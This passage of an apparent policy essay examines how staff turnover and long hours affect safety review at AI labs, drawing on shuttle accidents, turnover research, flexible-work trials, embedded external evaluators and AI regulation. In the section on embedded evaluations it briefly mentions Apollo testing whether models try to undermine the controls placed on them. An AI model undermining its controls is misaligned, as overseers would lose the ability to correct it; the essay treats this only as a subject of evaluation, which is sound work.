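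These studies measured cost and output rather than safety, which can fall as output rises. Thompson (1997) found that substantial gains in output per worker at Calship, a large Californian shipyard, came with lower quality, and its ships became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews. A lab that tests models faster each year could likewise be wrong to take its speed as a sign of experience, because the quality of its tests may have fallen.

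### Workforce cuts before the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) considered NASA's organisation as important a cause as the foam.

The board's report described large cuts to the shuttle workforce. Over three years in the early 1990s, the number of contractors fell from about 28,400 to 22,400, and NASA's own staff from about 4,000 to 3,000. NASA also handed much of the daily work to a single contractor, so fewer of its own engineers knew the details well enough to check them. NASA started hiring again around 2000, after outside reviewers warned about the effects of the cuts.

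Inexperience also affected the damage analysis done during the flight. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer program that Boeing's staff in California had run or supervised. Boeing had just transferred the work to Houston, where the analyst had used the program only twice. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces the program was designed for. The analyst had doubts about using the program but didn't consult the more experienced staff in California.

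Boeing still employed people who knew the program well, so this was more a failure to use experience than a loss of it. Better advice might not have changed the result. The program predicted that damage in some places would go deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers thought it tended to overestimate damage.

The board also described causes that had little to do with lost experience. Managers turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing in orbit. NASA was under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and its safety staff depended on the programme they were supposed to check. The accident shows how a loss of expertise can combine with schedule pressure, but one accident can't show how much the cuts added to the risk.

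### When experience makes people complacent

Shuttle engineers and managers had seen foam come off before. It had happened on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable images. The original design rules did not allow foam to strike the shuttle, but after so many safe landings, NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If foam destroyed one shuttle in 50, the chance of 60 safe flights in a row would still be about 30%. A reviewer who has seen worrying test results before a dozen harmless launches has even less reason for confidence.

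NASA made a similar mistake before the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that led them to accept such risks the "normalization of deviance". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this history to AI and lists relentless rush work among the conditions that precede disasters. Overwork could therefore make the problem worse even if nobody leaves, because a tired team has less time to ask whether an old exception is still safe.

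In a 2017 study of government inspections at American medical device factories, George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah found signs that investigators who returned to the same factory became complacent, and they suggested rotating investigators. The study is closer to safety review than most research on turnover because it concerns people whose job is to find problems. But rotating experienced inspectors between factories is different from replacing them with beginners.

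### How turnover can improve what an organisation knows

James March explained in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) how an organisation could benefit from losing people who know more than their replacements. In his computer model, the world consists of 30 facts, each with two possible values. Each of the 50 employees is right, wrong or undecided about each fact. The organisation also has an official view, the "code", which stands for its rules and accepted practices.

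Employees gradually adopt the views in the code, and the code changes to match employees whose views are correct on more facts than the code. If employees learn the code quickly, their views soon all match it, and any mistake they share becomes permanent because nobody is left to correct it.

Newcomers arrive with random views, so they usually know less than the people they replace, but they can still improve the code. Suppose the code is right about 20 of the 30 facts, and a newcomer adopts all of it except two points where the code is wrong and the newcomer is right. The newcomer is now right about 22 facts, and those two points can be used to correct the code. In March's simulations, moderate turnover therefore improved the code when employees adopted its views quickly. When they adopted them slowly, the team already had enough disagreement, and turnover only removed knowledge.

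March's model shows that turnover can help in theory, but it isn't evidence that turnover does help in real organisations. It assumes that the organisation can recognise who is right, which is hard in safety work, where it may take an accident to show who was. It also assumes that newcomers can influence the rules, but a new reviewer who questions a test in the first month may find everybody too busy to answer.

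The model also gives little reason to let experienced staff leave AI labs. A lab that doubles in size in a year gets plenty of newcomers from growth alone, without having to lose the people they could learn from. Departures are more likely to be useful in a small safety team that has worked together for years.

### When fresh eyes are worth more than experience

Whether turnover does more good or harm depends partly on which problems a team is likely to miss. Suppose an experienced reviewer catches 80% of ordinary problems but only 10% of those the team has learned to ignore, while a newcomer catches 60% of the ordinary problems and 40% of the ignored ones. The table shows the share of all problems that at least one of two reviewers would catch, assuming they work independently.

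| Share of problems the team has learned to ignore | Two experienced reviewers | One experienced reviewer and one newcomer | Two newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 90% | 83% |
| 20% | 81% | 83% | 80% |
| 40% | 65% | 74% | 76% |

With these invented numbers, the mixed pair is best when the team has learned to ignore between about 13% and 31% of problems. Two experienced reviewers do better below that range, and two newcomers do better above it. The benefit of mixing may be larger than the table shows, because reviewers who have worked together for years tend to miss the same things.

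Departures should therefore do the most harm where the knowledge is unwritten, few people share it, and the work must be done before a replacement can learn it. This fits the difference between emergency and planned patients. Turnover is more likely to help where a team has had many near misses without consequences and the newcomers have seen the work done elsewhere. Turnover can do both in the same team. If long hours drive out the only reviewer who understands a biological weapons test, the replacement may run that test badly but notice that the threshold for another test was set carelessly.

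### The closest match to safety review

Of these settings, shuttle flight review is most like safety review at an AI lab. In both, a few experts interpret ambiguous results before a deadline, managers make the final decision, and the worst outcomes are too rare for anyone to learn much from their frequency. Software projects have more similar staff and tools, but the people in those studies mostly wrote the code, so the results combine errors they made with errors they failed to catch.

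The factory study offers better evidence on cause and effect than the shuttle programme, but a factory is less like an AI lab. The study had millions of devices and a regular payday to work with, while the shuttle programme had two fatal accidents, each with many causes.

AI labs differ from all of these settings in ways that could reduce the harm from turnover. A lab can repeat most tests within hours, while NASA could not fly the same mission twice. A lab can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded.

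Other differences could make turnover more harmful at AI labs. When a nurse changes hospitals, the remaining colleagues have the same training and a written record for each patient, but a lab may have only one or two people who know how a particular test fails. A missed problem in a widely used model could also affect far more people than a badly assembled phone.

OpenAI's estimated turnover of 18% a year is about 1.6% a month. If long hours doubled that rate, and review failures rose in the same proportion as hospital deaths did with nurse turnover, review failures would increase by a little under 2%. At that scale, a lab would hardly notice the average effect of a few more resignations, and the main danger would be losing somebody whose knowledge nobody else had. The increase could be much larger if the right comparison is with deaths from mistakes instead of all deaths.

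## What labs can do to keep staff and preserve knowledge

A lab can try to keep its experienced reviewers and prepare for when they leave. There is much better evidence on how to keep people than on how to preserve what they know, because two randomised trials, both including many technical staff, have tested whether more control over working time reduces resignations.

### Flexible work

*Can a Flexibility/Support Initiative Reduce Turnover Intentions and Exits?* (Moen, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in the IT division of a large American company. The researchers randomly assigned some of 56 groups of staff to a programme called STAR. Employees in these groups could choose their hours and work from home without asking, as long as they met their deadlines. Their supervisors learned how to support staff with family and personal commitments. The training took eight hours for employees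 and 12 for managers. In the other groups, staff still needed approval from top management to work from home.

Over almost three years, 7.57% of the STAR staff resigned, compared with 11.27% of the others. After accounting for layoffs, the resignation rate was 40% lower under STAR. Only 92 people resigned in total, so the true reduction could plausibly be anything from about 9% to 61%.

However, the company laid off 7.16% of the STAR staff and 4.71% of the others, a difference that may be due to chance. As a result, almost the same share of each group was still there at the end, 85.3% of the STAR staff and 84.0% of the others. A lab would likewise gain very little by persuading its reviewers to stay if it then closed their team.

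Moen and colleagues compared subgroups only on how seriously people were, after a year, thinking of quitting. STAR's effect on those intentions did not clearly depend on sex, age, marital status or how easily someone could find a similar job. The effect was larger for newer employees than for long-serving ones, but only among people who learned partway through the study that another firm was buying the company.

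The other trial took place at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) followed 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance for six months from August 2021. Employees born on an odd day of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others had to come to the office every day.

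| Group | Quit, office only | Quit, two days at home |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.20% | 4.80% |
| Women | 9.19% | 4.18% |
| Men | 6.15% | 5.15% |
| Non-managers | 8.59% | 5.33% |
| Managers | 2.96% | 3.13% |
| Commute over 90 minutes a day | 6.00% | 2.89% |

The differences between groups are less certain than they look. Bloom and colleagues describe the effect as significantly larger for women than for men, but their standard errors imply that a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in nine. The difference between managers and non-managers is about as uncertain.

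Hybrid work did not seem to harm performance at Trip.com. Over the next two years, Bloom and colleagues found no difference in performance reviews or promotions, and the engineers who could work from home wrote as many lines of code as the others. Each resignation cost the company about $20,000, according to The Star's *Study: Hybrid work models 'improved job satisfaction and reduced quit rates'* (2024). The company estimated that lower attrition had saved it millions of dollars, according to Stanford University's *Hybrid work is a win-win-win for companies, workers* (2024).

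Neither trial provides good evidence that flexible work keeps senior people in particular. This is surprising, because office mandates seem to drive out senior staff first. One explanation is that people resent losing a freedom more than they value gaining one. Managers at Trip.com were also less keen on working from home to begin with. Most safety reviewers don't manage anyone, though, so the result for non-managers may be more relevant to labs.

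*Does Enhancing Work-Time Control and Flexibility Reduce Turnover?* (Moen, Kelly and Hill, 2011), an earlier study, also supports flexible work. It followed 775 employees at a corporate headquarters where some departments had begun to judge staff by results instead of time at work. Over eight months, 6% of staff in those departments left, compared with 11% in the others, according to SHRM's *Study: Flexible Schedules Reduce Conflict, Lower Turnover*. The departments were not chosen at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

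All three schemes changed when and where people worked, and none was designed to reduce the amount of work. IBJ, an Indiana business newspaper that covered an earlier version of the Trip.com study, reported that employees worked about 80 minutes less on days they worked from home but about 30 minutes more on other workdays and at weekends. If the 30 minutes applies to each of the other five days, the weekly total hardly changed.

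The trials therefore can't show what would happen if a lab shortened its hours. For an employee with a one-hour commute each way, two days at home would save four hours a week, while cutting the norm from 70 hours to 60 would save ten. STAR also let people choose their hours only if they met their deadlines. If a launch takes 80 hours of work a week, employees would mostly be choosing when to work those 80 hours.

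The American trial is a poor match for the labs in other ways. About 4% of the comparison group resigned each year, far below the 18% estimated for OpenAI. The staff were 46 years old on average, had worked there for over 14 years, and faced a weak job market. Working from home won't keep a reviewer who leaves for a much larger offer or because managers ignored a warning. Still, STAR took only a day of training per employee, so a lab could try it without losing much.

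### Part-time posts and spare staff

Part-time posts would help carers more directly, as they do in pharmacy, provided colleagues can easily take over from each other. Two part-time reviewers could share a job if they kept a common log and overlapped for four hours each week to hand over work. If each worked 30 hours a week, the lab would pay for 60 hours and get 52 hours of review, because the handover would take four hours from each reviewer. The lab might also keep two people who would otherwise have left.

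Long hours can undermine part-time posts. At a lab where people normally work 70 hours a week, a 60% post means 42 hours, which is full-time almost anywhere else. A lab would have to define part-time work as a set number of hours rather than a percentage of what colleagues work.

Staff may also be afraid to ask. Women at Trip.com were less likely than men to volunteer to join the experiment early, even though hybrid work later seemed to help them more. Bloom and colleagues suggest that women worried more about how volunteering would look to their managers. This fear is reasonable where managers treat long hours as a sign of commitment, as partners did at the two law firms. STAR avoided the problem by giving everyone in a group the same permission.

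Positions for returning parents need to last for several years after a birth, because mothers among the Chicago business graduates were still reducing their hours after the first year. Parents also become temporarily more cautious after a first child, which is another reason for a safety team to keep them.

Labs already offer some support to parents. In job advertisements from 2025, Anthropic promised flexible working hours and generous parental leave, and OpenAI offered at least 20 weeks of paid parental leave. Little is publicly known about whether either lab would let a safety reviewer work three days a week, or how many staff take their full leave.

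Leave is only useful if people can take it without stopping a review. Suppose a team needs eight reviewers at work each day, and each person is away 15% of the time because of holidays, illness or parental leave. A team of eight has enough reviewers only 27% of the time. With ten reviewers, this rises to 82%, and with twelve, to 98%. The benefit is smaller if people tend to be away at the same time, for example during school holidays.

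Two extra reviewers add 25% to the team's salary bill. A manager who needs people for the next launch may also be tempted to take them, and once they have permanent work of their own, the team has no spare capacity again. A lab could guard against this by giving them work that can wait, such as repairing tests and writing up old decisions.

### Keeping knowledge inside the lab

Nobody seems to have run a trial of how safety teams can best preserve knowledge. The case for most measures rests on common sense and on examples of organisations losing knowledge.

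The easiest measure is to write down the reasons for a decision when it is made. A useful note on a safety threshold would give the evidence for it, the alternatives the team rejected, any objections, and what would justify a change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lowering of standards without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. A new head of safety would have the same difficulty if the lab's private records were no better.

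Such notes might take an hour each. They fail when people write them afterward to make the decision look better, or when staff leave out their doubts because a court might read them. A separate space for objections, which the approving manager can't edit, would reduce the first problem but probably make the second worse.

Incident records should cover near misses as well as accidents, since labs have few accidents to learn from. The most useful entries explain why something took so long or why a check failed. People will leave out their own mistakes if managers use the records to decide whom to blame. AI agents can now draft much of a record from logs and messages, but they can't include unrecorded conversations.

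Handovers work best when both people do the job together for a while. In a team of 20 with 18% annual attrition, a month of overlap for every departure would take 3.6 months of extra staff time a year, or 1.5% of the team's total. This overlap can be hard to arrange because many American employees give only two weeks' notice, and a lab may immediately cut off access for someone who is joining a rival.

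It is safer to have two people who can run each critical test before anyone resigns. Suppose a lab has 30 such tests and 18% of reviewers leave each year. If only one person can run each test, the lab can expect to lose that person on five or six tests a year. With two people per test, it can expect to lose both on about one test a year, even if it replaces nobody during that year. The second estimate assumes that people leave independently, but two reviewers who work for the same manager and were overruled in the same dispute may well resign in the same month.

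The second person also has to run the test regularly, unlike the Boeing analyst who had barely used the damage-prediction program before *Columbia*'s last flight. Taking turns would keep both reviewers in practice, though it would slow the work somewhat.

Exit interviews are easy to run but unreliable. Someone who wants a reference has reason to be polite, and OpenAI's former non-disparagement terms show that departing staff may have much more than a reference to lose. Interviewers could learn more by asking about the work than about feelings: which tests the person doesn't trust, which results they always check twice, and which promises they think the lab has forgotten. Asking again six months later, once the person has settled into a new job, might produce franker answers.

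All of these measures miss knowledge that people don't realise they have. In the invented example, the reviewer who always reran frozen tests might not mention the habit in an interview, because to her it was just part of running the test. A successor would be more likely to notice it by watching her work. Records are also a poor way to pass on a sense that a model's answers are too smooth, or knowledge of which manager will listen to a worry that nobody can yet prove.

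New reviewers could learn some of this judgement by practising on old cases. A lab could give them the raw results from past reviews, including some with known errors, and compare their conclusions with those of experienced colleagues. This exercise would take several days of the experienced reviewers' time and would teach people to spot only the kinds of error the lab already knows about. But it would let the lab measure how many more errors an experienced reviewer catches than a newcomer, and no lab seems to have published that figure.

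### Evaluators from outside the lab

Outside evaluators can hold knowledge that a lab might lose. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details from their reports but can't veto publication.

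This kind of access matters for institutional memory because much of a lab's safety depends on its habits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator who only sees a finished model shortly before release can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. An evaluator who works inside the lab for a year could notice that nobody has run a certain test since the person who wrote it left.

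Much of what the evaluators learn will stay private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain what kinds of evidence were missing. The METR staff who saw the evidence still know it, so they could remind Anthropic of it even though they can't tell the public.

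OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

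None of the four has staffing or turnover as its stated subject. A stay of six weeks or four months is also too short to preserve what a team knows from one generation of models to the next. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

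The rules on conversations matter especially for unwritten knowledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing anything it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a reviewer tells Apollo that only one person understands a test, the public may never find out. But Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

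Sam Altman pledged employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider OpenAI's programme far short of that. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a firm finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). Transluce's short stay may be less useful than one of its terms, which sends its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could keep them even if the head of safety changed again.

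Evaluators can lose staff too. Intense testing has contributed to mental health problems at the UK AI Security Institute. If each member of a six-person team has an 18% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all six stay is 30%. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. This protects their independence, but they then lack the financial reason to stay that lab employees have, and a lab can easily outbid their employer. A lab could also buy the whole organisation. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

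Larger firms could make the supply of evaluators more stable. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture can more easily replace an evaluator who resigns than a small nonprofit can, but consultants who move between clients might not stay long enough to learn a lab's habits. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

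### Laws and safety frameworks

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on safety staffing. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. They also agree to promote a healthy risk culture, in which people are encouraged to take risks seriously. According to the Code, one sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

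The Code sets no minimum number of reviewers, doesn't limit their hours, and has no provision for companies to report turnover. It is also voluntary. Signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, but Meta declined to sign in 2025.

American state laws rely more on what companies promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that makes an important change to its framework must also publish its reasons, so future staff should have at least a public version of them. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't set staffing levels.

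New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These main duties don't cover how many reviewers a lab employs or how long they stay. If auditors check a lab against its own framework, they could enforce a promise to have two qualified people for each critical test, but only if the lab had made that promise. The prospect of a fine gives labs a reason not to make it.

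Companies promise little in this area in their current frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies on 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Risk governance covered six topics: risk culture, decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The median company scored 20% for governance as a whole. A company that matched the best existing promise on every criterion would score 75%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting promises their rivals have already made.

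A senior risk executive or an internal auditor could keep track of a lab's past promises when a safety leader leaves. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure only what companies have written down, so a lab's actual practices may be better or worse than its framework describes.

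Under a simple disclosure rule, labs could publish each year the size of their safety teams, the median time members have worked there, and the share who left. This would cost almost nothing, since personnel departments already have the figures. A lab could make its figures look better by reclassifying engineers as safety staff, so an auditor or embedded evaluator would need to check who counts as safety staff.

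### Shorter hours and the race between labs

The main objection to shorter hours is that a lab would fall behind its rivals. If a safety-minded lab loses its lead to a careless one, the public could be less safe despite the first lab's well-rested reviewers. Supporters of shorter hours reply that better retention and fewer errors would make up for the lost time.

Better retention alone probably wouldn't make up for the work lost to shorter hours. Suppose a lab cuts its norm from 70 hours a week to 55, output is proportional to hours, and each departure loses the lab a year of one person's work. That last assumption is consistent with an estimate, cited by Moen and colleagues, that replacing a white-collar employee costs at least a year's pay. If 18% of staff leave each year, the 70-hour schedule yields the equivalent of 57.4 hours of work per person per week. If shorter hours reduced departures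 by 40%, as STAR did, the 55-hour schedule would yield 49.1. Output would fall by about 15%, compared with 21% if departures stayed the same, and people would have to get 17% more done per hour for the lab to break even.

That gain may be realistic for exhausted people. If Sergey Brin is right that a 60-hour week is the most productive, cutting from 80 hours to 60 would not reduce output. But Brin gave no data, and researchers who work 80 hours by choice may be the ones who tire least.

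Reducing errors adds only a little to what a lab itself gains from shorter hours. Suppose a serious review failure delays a lab by three months, and shorter hours reduce the yearly chance of such a failure from 10% to 8%. On average, the lab saves about two days a year. Most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on people outside the lab, so a lab that counts only its own losses will choose longer hours than would be best for everyone.

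The objection is much weaker for safety teams than for a whole lab. If reviewers make up 5% of staff, a lab could cut their week from 70 hours to 55 and keep the same total hours of review by hiring extra reviewers equal to about 1.4% of its workforce. Experienced colleagues would have to spend time training them, but the engineers' schedule wouldn't have to change.

Shortening hours only for the safety team could weaken its reviewers' influence. If engineers and executives decide to launch at ten at night, a reviewer who went home at six isn't there to object. A lab that did this would also need a rule that nobody approves a release until the responsible reviewer has seen the final results and had a working day to respond.
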